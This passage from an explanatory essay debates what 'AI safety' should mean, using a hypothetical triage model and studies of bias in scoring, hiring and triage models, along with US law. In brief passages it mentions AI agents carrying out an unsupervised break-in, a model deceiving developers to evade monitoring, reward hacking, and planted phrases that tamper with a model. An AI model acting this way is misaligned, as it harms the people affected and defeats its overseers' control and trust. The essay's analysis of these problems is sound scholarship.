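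Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated, true cases have the same average score in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same share of true cases. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a panel of judges or nurses faces the same conflict.

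These theorems don't excuse every gap. The triage model's miss rates and PPVs are both unequal, so making one equal would not sacrifice equality in the other. If the model missed 5% of urgent patients in both groups and kept its false alarm rate of 10%, the PPVs would be 51% and 70%, which is consistent with the formula. The theorems don't show whether the maker could build such a model in practice.

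The formula also takes p as given, but p has to be measured. Reoffending is normally measured by new arrests, because nobody can count the crimes that police never hear of. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's measured p is too high, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to this biased record. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the same point about using a defendant's previous offences to predict future ones.

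### A score that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known case of a misleading record comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the program asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

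The study used the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

The score predicted the next year's cost of care, as its makers intended. Although sicker people generally need more treatment, cost understated how ill Black patients were, because they had less access to care and hospitals and insurers spent less on them at the same level of illness. In the sample as a whole, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above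 the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This result is old and covers only one algorithm at one hospital, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. It still matters because the mistake is easy to make. The hospital with the triage model should ask what "urgent" meant in the training data. If it meant "a nurse sent this patient through first", the model learned the nurses' habits, including their mistakes. If the nurses and the model both missed a patient, a test against the same records would count that as a correct decision, so the true miss rate in group B could be higher than 10%.

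### Language models that screen applicants and patients

Language models are trained on a great deal of prejudiced text, and may treat applicants differently because of their names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with a method economists use on human employers. They wrote pairs of applications, identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans, and asked 14 language models whether to call each applicant for a phone interview. Each model was given 24,024 pairs, based on about 6,000 real job advertisements.

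The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the white name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points over all pairs. An earlier experiment with large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points for human employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the other six showed a small gap or none. Most of the newer models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex.

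Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they trained models to avoid prejudice, though the experiment could not test this. They regard a preference in either direction as unfair. The result also counts against a simple forecast by Bohdal and colleagues, who expected each generation of models to learn from the biased decisions of the last. In their toy model, bias compounds, so at 10% a round it would double in just over seven rounds. In hiring models, the direction of the bias reversed, probably because developers intervened. Such a feedback loop is easier to imagine at a hospital that retrains the triage model on its own records. If the model missed an urgent patient who then went home and never came back, she might appear in the next training set as someone who could have waited.

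An average over thousands of job advertisements can conceal a bias that only some of them trigger. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that varied the wording of advertisements given to six models that anyone can download. Wording that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label stating the candidate's group, whereas Gao and colleagues' models were given only a name. A company should therefore test its recruiting model with its own advertisements and the information its forms collect.

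Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, ran a similar test on emergency triage. They took the records of 205 real patients, wrote 12 versions of each case that differed only in the patient's sex and race, and dropped the cases with too little information. Seven language models then rated each patient's urgency from one (most urgent) to five. Five models gave significantly different ratings depending on race, sex or a combination of the two. For identical symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05. White men had the lowest priority in three of the seven models, once in a tie with Asian men, which differs from the usual pattern of disadvantage in health care. When the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men shrank from 0.66 to 0.23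 of a level.

These are older models and the sample is small, so the ranking of groups may not hold elsewhere. The method is also limited because changing the label on a record only shows whether the model reacts to the label. The triage model could pass this test and still miss 10% of the urgent patients in group B, for example because it was trained on fewer of them or because they describe chest pain in different words.

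### What American law forbids

American discrimination law makes much the same distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and it can be proved without showing that the employer meant to discriminate. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the job requires it, but loses if it refused an alternative that would have worked as well and excluded fewer people.

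The two doctrines can conflict. An employer whose test screens out too many Black applicants has to find a better test rather than lower the pass mark for them, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting scores by race.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment law, uses the four-fifths rule as a first check for possible disparate impact. The rule compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate, and a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. Kusner and Loftus give the example of an employer that offers jobs to 25% of women, the group with the highest rate, and so should offer them to at least 20% of men.

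The four-fifths rule was written for hiring and can give misleading results in triage. The model easily passes when the rule is applied to detection rates, with a ratio of 0.95. When the rule is applied to the share of patients flagged, the ratio is 18.5/26, or 0.71, which is a warning sign of discrimination against group A, even though the model serves that group better. A perfect model would do even worse on this second measure, with a ratio of 0.5.

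In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. The EEOC had earlier supported a job applicant's lawsuit over AI screening and cited its own guidance on the subject, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The president's order cannot repeal the main employment discrimination law, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact. Workers can still sue on their own, but without the support of an agency that has the power to investigate.

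Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, filed that lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, against the software company Workday in February 2023. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) summarises his claim that Workday's system for recommending applicants had a disparate impact by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether he could sue it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court held Workday could count as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

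In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, which could bring in millions of people. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts had already reached that conclusion, HR Dive reports, but the court hearing the Workday case refused to dismiss the claim. In June Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). Workday had objected that the state's law did not cover people who live outside California and apply for jobs outside it. These rulings all concern who may sue and under which law, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

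Colorado tried to prevent such cases rather than wait for lawsuits. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that make important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, and required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, xAI challenged it in federal court, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189.

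The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It keeps duties to disclose and to keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision, and it gives the people affected certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Disclosure helps with injuries that victims would otherwise never notice, since people who know that a model judged them can ask questions. It does much less about unequal error rates, which a company may disclose without correcting them.

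In early December 2026 the new law was not yet in force either. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) wrote in *A view from DC* on 20 November that it would take effect on 1 January 2027. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October, when the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another twelve months to comply. The state had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). An unintended gap like the triage model's would probably not be an early priority. Europe regulates such systems in advance, through the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses.

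### Injustice or danger

Some people think all of this matters but is not about safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and should have different names.

A philosopher could make the objection more precise by separating wrongs from harms. If a model rejects a woman for a job because of her sex, and she finds a better one a week later, the employer has wronged her even though she is no worse off. Safety engineers ask how much risk is tolerable, and may accept four serious injuries per 10,000 patients, but it would be odd to ask how many sexist rejections per 10,000 are tolerable. On this view, people have a right not to suffer discrimination, and a company that treats discrimination as one more risk will start trading it against other risks.

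The distinction is sound, but the triage model still poses a safety problem. A missed heart attack is an injury by any definition, and an engineer can find the higher risk in group B by comparing the two groups, without a theory of justice. Fairness researchers add the habit of looking for such differences. Decisions about loans and jobs are harder to treat as safety problems, because engineers do not normally count a lost opportunity as harm. For these decisions, "discriminatory" describes the wrong more precisely than "unsafe" does, and there is a body of law on discrimination.

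Another doubt is whether anyone can measure unfairness as a harm. A gap between two rates isn't itself an injury, and a hospital could close it by harming more people. If the model missed 10% of urgent patients in group A, as it does in group B, the miss rates would be equal, but 20 more people a year would be seriously harmed. The size of the harm also depends on the baseline. The model seriously harms ten more people in group B than it would with group A's miss rate, but only two more than the nurses did.

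Fairness researchers can answer the first point by looking at the error in the worst-off group instead of the gap between groups. Bohdal and colleagues call this max-min fairness, under which the fairer of two models is the one with the smaller error in its worst group. Making the model worse for group A then doesn't make it fairer. The hazard also usually indicates which measure to use, which makes the conflict between measures less of an obstacle. Triage endangers people mainly by missing those who need care, so the miss rate should come first. False alarms matter more in pretrial detention than in triage, because each one can jail someone who would not have reoffended.

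Even so, whether the model is fairer than the nurses depends on what the hospital counts. The miss rate for the worst-off group fell from 10.5% under the nurses (group A) to 10% under the model (group B), which makes the model slightly fairer. But group B had the most serious harm per 10,000 patients under both, and that rate rose from 9 to 10, which makes the model less fair. The hospital should choose between these measures before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick whichever one favoured the model it wanted to buy.

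## How wide the word should be

Whether discrimination counts as a safety problem is part of a wider dispute about what "safety" should mean. Some people want to keep "AI safety" for catastrophes, or to give every problem its own name. Others want the term to cover all the harm that AI does. Fearnley and Habli take neither side and describe how the meaning has widened.

### Keeping the word for catastrophe

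Yudkowsky wants different names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. He told Albergotti that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". These two problems do call for different methods. A bank can count its refusals by group, find an unfair gap and correct the model, but nobody could correct a model after it had caused human extinction.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on extinction risks. He would name each worry separately, so that people worried about deepfakes, for example, talk about deepfakes.

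The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects people from physical harm at work. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, and he doubts that any agency could do the equivalent for AI. This is a fair argument against the broadest meaning of safety, but it doesn't support limiting the word to catastrophes, because the agency also deals with workplace accidents, most of which injure one or two people.

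Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AGI is a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Soares takes the threshold from Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute.

A safety engineer would find this astonishing. If the victims were a random eighth of humanity, each person would have a one in 16 chance of dying, about 600 times the highest annual risk that Britain's Health and Safety Executive lets an industrial activity impose on a member of the public.

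Soares does not think such a risk is tolerable. He expects near-certain disaster from current methods, and believes that anyone who got the risk of disaster from a useful AGI down to 50% would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce it much further. He compares this to finding a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. If someone ran the circuit 10,000 times and its errors were independent, the majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison may not hold for AGI, though, because the 50% might come from doubt about whether the makers' whole theory of how to control it is correct. If that theory is wrong, applying it 10,000 times would repeat the same mistake.

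The triage model would pass Soares's threshold even if it missed every urgent patient in the country. He therefore adds that the AGI must be powerful enough to end the period in which someone else might build a lethal one. He prefers "alignment" to "safety" because people hear "safety" as a promise never to take risks. "Alignment" roughly means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.

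### California's legal threshold

A law needs a threshold that a company can apply, and California adopted one in September 2025 in SB 53. The law, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations.

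The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

| Foreseeable event | More than 50 victims in one incident? | Listed behaviour? | Catastrophic risk? |
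|---|---|---|---|
| The triage model seriously harms 40 patients a year, one at a time | No | No | No |
| 500 hospitals use it, and it seriously harms 20,000 patients a year, one at a time | No | No | No |
| A faulty update hides urgent flags at all 500 hospitals one night, and 60 patients die | Yes | No | No |
| A frontier model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |

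According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, which would have excluded the last case too. By September 2025 the number was 50, according to a later Assembly analysis. The law's opening findings include no reason for either number, whereas aviation regulators derived their one-in-a-billion limit from past accidents.

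Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which happened in the law's first year and which many people would call a safety failure. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake.

The wording suggests why such a case need not be reported. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a computer break-in usually doesn't. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed behaviours, but without casualties it would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has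 materially increased. Engineers would want reports of other near misses too, because these give warning with the least harm.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

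People who want separate names could point to SB 53 as a model, since it deals with catastrophes and leaves discrimination to other laws. But those other laws have to exist, and Colorado's experience shows how easily they can be narrowed.

### One word for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest meaning. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think that many researchers would agree if asked, but that the field often behaves as if one of two narrower definitions were true.

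| Definition | What belongs to AI safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any work that aims to reduce harm from AI | Work with other aims, such as deciding who may legitimately hold power over AI |
| Catastrophic Conception | Work on catastrophic harm from future systems | Bias, loss of privacy, misinformation, economic harm |
| Engineering Conception | Work that reduces harm with the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical arguments about whether AI would seek power, proposals to license developers |

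Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition would be best to have, rather than which one people use. They think a definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI does.

On the first purpose, they argue that only the aim of reducing harm connects projects as different as software that detects unusual inputs and philosophical work on power-seeking. The Catastrophic Conception fits badly because most technical work uses existing models, and the methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. Under that definition, two teams could run nearly the same experiment, but only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing safety research. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophers, whose arguments helped start the field. A definition wider than the Safety Conception would add projects that have nothing in common with the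 rest.

On the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. In the "Safe Scenario", people choose projects and consult experts according to how much each would help reduce harm from AI. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", they do the same, but only for catastrophic harm from future systems. In the "Engineering Scenario", they consider only engineering methods and engineers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the two restricted communities to prevent less harm, because both automatically pass over some useful work. They also worry that companies could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

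They conclude that the same conferences should accept both kinds of research, and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### Whether a broad field would rank work by merit

The comparison of communities assumes much of its conclusion. If the ranking is right, choosing the best projects from a full list can't turn out worse than choosing from part of that list, so the comparison is set up to favor the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would need to show that real funders who adopted the broad definition would rank projects by merit. A definition only determines which projects are on the list, and funders can still rank them by fashion or by whose work they already know.

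Even funders who tried to rank projects by merit would struggle. Suppose one project would retest triage models across the country and almost certainly save 50 lives. Another, at the same cost, would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by one in 10,000, which saves 100 lives on average. The second project is better unless the true reduction is one in 100,000, in which case it saves only ten on average. The funder probably couldn't find out by experiment which figure is right.

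Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. In a field that ranks everything together, such work could crowd out work on catastrophes for that reason alone. In response to a similar worry, they say that the Safe Scenario only stops work on catastrophes from getting priority automatically, and that this work will still come first if it has more merit, though they suspect it doesn't. This again assumes that the ranking is accurate. Someone who distrusts the ranking could reasonably prefer that work on catastrophes be a separate field with its own budget.

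Their comparison also leaves out other fields. If AI ethics researchers work on bias, it still gets attention when safety researchers ignore it. Their point about access is the best reply to this, since politicians who want to hear about "safety" may invite researchers from only one of the two fields.

The wide official meaning of "safety" does not seem to have produced a wide field of research. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook the share on ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

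Part of this result comes from the method. The language models had to put each paper in a single class. Silva's definition of safety covered misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, while discrimination came under ethics, so a paper about racial bias was unlikely to count as safety. Another finding depends less on this sorting. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms, so even researchers who study this harm rarely call it a safety problem.

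### How the meaning widened

Fearnley and Habli take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually widen in meaning. One of his examples is "bullying", which in the 1970s meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later came to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act or an unintended one, which Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of case, such as adults shunning a colleague or people sending threats online, which he calls horizontal creep.

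Fearnley and Habli measure creep from the engineers' definition of safety, which covers harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that many writers already treat AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, and that industrial standards contain this definition. They also choose it for convenience, because engineers broadly agree on what it means.

From that starting point, the word has spread horizontally to injustice. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted "AI safety" to include discriminatory hiring, damage to democracy and poor working conditions among the people who help to build AI. The word has also spread vertically, from severe psychological injury down to anxiety, loneliness and low mood. At the hospital, it would be horizontal creep to treat a leak of patients' records as a safety problem, and vertical creep to treat a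 patient's irritation at a low triage score as one.

Fearnley and Habli also class extinction as horizontal creep, though some people believe that AI safety began with it. They do so because this worry includes the loss of human control and of humanity's ability to create value, as well as deaths. That seems only partly right. The death of everyone is harm to human health on the largest possible scale, so an engineer could count it without changing the definition. Only a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything is a new kind of harm.

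Supporters of a broader meaning of "safe" see two benefits. People who assess risks consider more of them and may notice how they interact. People who write safety cases also have to state which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, because the word alone no longer makes this clear.

The drawbacks of a broad definition include quarrels within the field and an overloaded discipline. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague definition also helps companies present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word will become useless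 in practice, while a definition that covers only the traditional harms may miss serious ones.

### Which meaning came first

Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, denies that the meaning of "safe" has widened. She told Albergotti that academic researchers first worked out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and that trust and safety teams at technology companies built on this work. Their definition, she said, was always broad. In her account, the British government changed the meaning in 2023, when its new AI Safety Institute concentrated on technical problems with future advanced systems.

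Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade the phrase "AI safety" was used mainly by a small group of people worried about catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini disagree with that group's definition but accept that it is as old as the phrase. But one insider says the group adopted the phrase around 2015 partly because it also covered problems such as driverless car crashes, which made the subject more respectable. If so, people who wanted to prevent extinction chose the phrase partly for its breadth and later regretted that choice.

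Nelson's case is stronger for the work than for the phrase. Companies had trust and safety teams dealing with fraud and abuse before most people had heard of AI safety, but those teams had no settled definition of "safety" to pass on. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, notes that the trust and safety field has struggled to define the word because so much depends on context.

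Engineers used "safety" long before either group, and some of them think AI researchers have both stretched and contradicted its meaning. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that alignment, the subject most closely associated with AI safety, should not count as a subset of safety.

Whether the meaning has crept therefore depends on where the history starts.

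| Starting point | What has changed since |
|---|---|
| Safety engineering | The word has widened to injustice, low mood and loss of human control |
| The phrase "AI safety" in the 2010s | The word has widened to bias, privacy and jobs |
| Trust and safety teams, as Nelson describes them | The word was already wide, and Britain narrowed it |

Fearnley and Habli's starting point works well for measuring how far a given use of "safe" is from the engineers' meaning, but it doesn't show that the engineers' meaning is the original one for AI, or the right one.

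### A definition that everyone could accept

Habli's definition, "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", is a good candidate for a common one because it allows for some risk and doesn't equate safety with meeting a specification. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* offers "the absence of harm" as a broad definition. No hospital would count as safe under that definition, because treatment sometimes harms patients.

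Nearly everyone in the dispute could accept Habli's wording, but they would mean different things by it.

| | What counts as harm | What makes the risk unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | The deaths of more than a billion people | A chance above 50% |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Thresholds that each large developer sets for itself |
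| Safety engineers | Injury, and damage to property or the environment | More risk than society tolerates |
| Lazar and Nelson | Also damage to human rights, social justice and democracy | No figure |

*Views on AI aren't binary – they're plural* (2023) distinguishes a concept, which is a general idea that people can share, such as justice, from a conception, which is a particular interpretation of that idea. Habli defines the concept of AI safety, and the dispute is over conceptions of it.

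Habli's definition of harm stays fairly close to the engineering tradition of physical and psychological injury. He considers discrimination and threats to democracy serious whether or not they count as safety problems. He wants engineers to take them into account where they affect safety, and to avoid safety measures that would worsen inequality. He also calls it "counterproductive" to consider safety apart from fairness. He therefore distinguishes safety from ethics but asks engineers to work on both. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which conference should accept a paper.

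Even when people agree on what counts as harm, "unacceptable" can be ambiguous. Suppose the hospital counts only serious injuries and accepts up to five per 10,000 patients. The triage model causes four per 10,000 overall, so it is safe. If the hospital applies the same limit to each group, the model is safe for group A, at 2.5, and unsafe for group B, at 10. Habli's definition doesn't specify whether the limit applies to all patients together or to each group separately.

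Who sets the limit on risk may matter as much as the limit itself. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety work, which measures a system against the risk society is willing to tolerate, from security work, which enforces a policy the system's owner writes. By that test, the paper argues, frontier developers' safety frameworks look more like security. SB 53 fits this description, since it requires large developers to publish and follow thresholds they define themselves. The distinction is less clear outside AI, because medical device makers also set their own criteria, although a regulator may review them.

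### Causes, urgency and politics

The case for using one word for these problems depends partly on their shared causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Another shared cause is a badly chosen target. The health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness and a model that collects its reward without doing the task were both trained on a poor substitute for what people wanted.

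But problems with the same cause may need different remedies. The makers of the health-care score could retrain it to predict illness and check the result against medical records. If a task is too complex for people to check, there may be no reliable record to compare the result with. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the problems need separate thought, but it doesn't show that the people who work on them have nothing to learn from each other.

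Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest a way for AI safety and AI ethics to learn from each other while keeping separate names. They studied 3,555 papers from the two fields and found common concerns about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. But a language model that scored the papers put 95.4% in a category for work that does not engage with tensions between the fields. Only 59 papers did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, which means stating the disagreements openly and working together where possible. They recommend joint work on particular problems but not necessarily a merger, because forcing the fields together could weaken independent lines of research.

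That seems more practical than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal, although it would currently rely on few people. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

Each side also fears that the other will divert attention from its own urgent concerns. Yudkowsky suspects that people who work on bias are broadening the word to shut down efforts to prevent extinction. Roytburg and Miller describe the opposite complaint, the "distraction argument", that speculation about extinction takes money and talent away from people AI already harms. Both complaints assume that the total amount of attention is roughly fixed.

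Silva's figures count against Yudkowsky's version. The study defined safety narrowly, so the papers it counted as safety research are mostly the kind of work he fears a broad meaning will crowd out. Their number rose from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,300 in 2025, while politicians and journalists began to use the word broadly. The broad meaning clearly did not prevent that growth, though it may not have caused any of it. The figures don't show whether the public or politicians became less worried about extinction as the word widened.

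The remaining worry is political. Someone who attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI told Albergotti that a broad definition mixes political subjects, such as content moderation, with less political ones, such as bioweapons. Conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was already responding in a similar way, calling the mixture "totally absurd" and saying it benefited people obsessed with diversity. Nelson replied that there is some support in both American parties for much of the broad agenda, including work on young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

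A narrow meaning of "safe" also attracts political attacks, but from different directions. Silva, drawing on work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, traces the AI safety movement's intellectual roots to eugenics and sees its neglect of racism as a result. *Views on AI aren't binary – they're plural* recommends separating the concept of AI safety from objectionable conceptions of it, so that people can criticise those conceptions without rejecting the whole subject. A narrow focus also doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's earlier bill on catastrophic risks, even though it had little to do with diversity.

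## Whether a model can be safe in every sense at once

Even if everyone agreed to use "safe" for all the disputed meanings, they would still need to know whether one model can be safe in every sense and whether a single measure could show it. The triage model counts as safe in some senses but not in others.

| Meaning of "safe" | What the triage model does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards under control | Seriously harms 4 in 10,000 patients overall, but 10 in 10,000 in group B | Safe under a limit of 5 for all patients together, unsafe under the same limit for each group |
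| Defensible in court | Seriously harms 40 patients a year, or 30 if a nurse double-checks | Defensible under Hand's formula only with the double check |
| Protected against tampering | Seriously harms 63 patients a year if someone plants the odd phrase in clinics' letters | Unsafe against that attacker |
| Non-discriminatory | Misses 5% of urgent patients in group A and 10% in group B | Unsafe |
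| No catastrophe | Harms patients one at a time | Safe under California's threshold |

Two criteria conflict when a change that improves a model's result on one worsens its result on the other, so whether they conflict depends on which changes are possible. Different verdicts don't prove a conflict, because a model that missed nobody, raised no false alarms and ignored planted phrases would pass every test in the table.

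### Two repairs

The hospital asks the maker to give both groups the same miss rate. The maker could raise group A's miss rate to 10% or lower group B's to 5%. Suppose lowering group B's rate means flagging more patients in that group, which raises its false alarm rate from 10% to 15%.

| | As bought | Group A raised to 10% | Group B lowered to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed in a year | 800 | 1,200 | 600 |
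| Patients seriously harmed in a year | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| False alarms in a year | 8,800 | 8,800 | 9,600 |
| Serious harm per 10,000, group A | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Serious harm per 10,000, group B | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Raising group A's miss rate to match group B's gives group B nothing, and the model then misses as many patients as the nurses did. Lowering group B's miss rate to match group A's prevents ten serious injuries a year, so the engineer and the discrimination lawyer would both favor it here. But it adds 800 false alarms, all in group B, which leaves the false alarm rates unequal. If the maker does this by lowering the threshold for group B alone, two patients with identical symptoms may get different flags because of their group, which American law forbids in hiring tests.

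The second repair adds 80 false alarms for each serious injury it prevents, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Under Hand's formula, at $300,000 per injury, the repair is worthwhile unless each false alarm costs more than $3,750. The hospital could estimate that cost by measuring how long other patients wait behind someone who did not need to go first. But the $300,000 figure is based on court awards, which vary with the victim's earnings.

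### An average, a maximum and a gap

Engineers mostly work with an average, security specialists with a maximum and discrimination lawyers with a comparison between groups. To combine these measures, someone has to choose weights, and no study of waiting times can show how much a gap between groups matters compared with the total number of injuries.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, give formulas for all three and for a combination. Their subject is how well image classifiers resist attack, but the arithmetic works for any score divided by group. They take the average over the groups and subtract the gap between best and worst, multiplied by a penalty λ that the user chooses. For the triage model, where lower is better, the gap is added instead:

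penalised miss rate = (miss rate in A + miss rate in B)/2 + λ × (difference between them)

The model as bought scores 7.5 + 5λ, and the version with group A's miss rate raised to 10% scores 10. Lower scores are better, so if λ is above 0.5, the formula ranks the version that seriously harms 20 more people a year as the better one. On the average alone, the model as bought is better. The maximum, which is the miss rate of the worse-off group, is 10% for both, so it doesn't separate them. Lowering group B's miss rate is the best option on all these measures, but only because none of them counts false alarms.

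The same problem arose with the two versions of the model under attack, where the choice depended on whether the chance of an attack was above about 21%. Nobody knows that chance, but it is a fact about the world, whereas λ is a judgement about how much fairness is worth.

### Experiments in which one kind of safety costs another

In the best-known experiment on a conflict between security and equal treatment, reported in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same neural network in two ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten equal-sized classes, including cats and cars. One version learned from ordinary pictures. The other went through adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pictures that an attacker has altered to fool it. The researchers then attacked both versions, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of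 255.

| Pictures the network gets wrong | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, unaltered | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Cats, unaltered | 11.3% | 34.8% |
| Cars, under attack | 100% | 34.3% |
| Cats, under attack | 100% | 82.7% |

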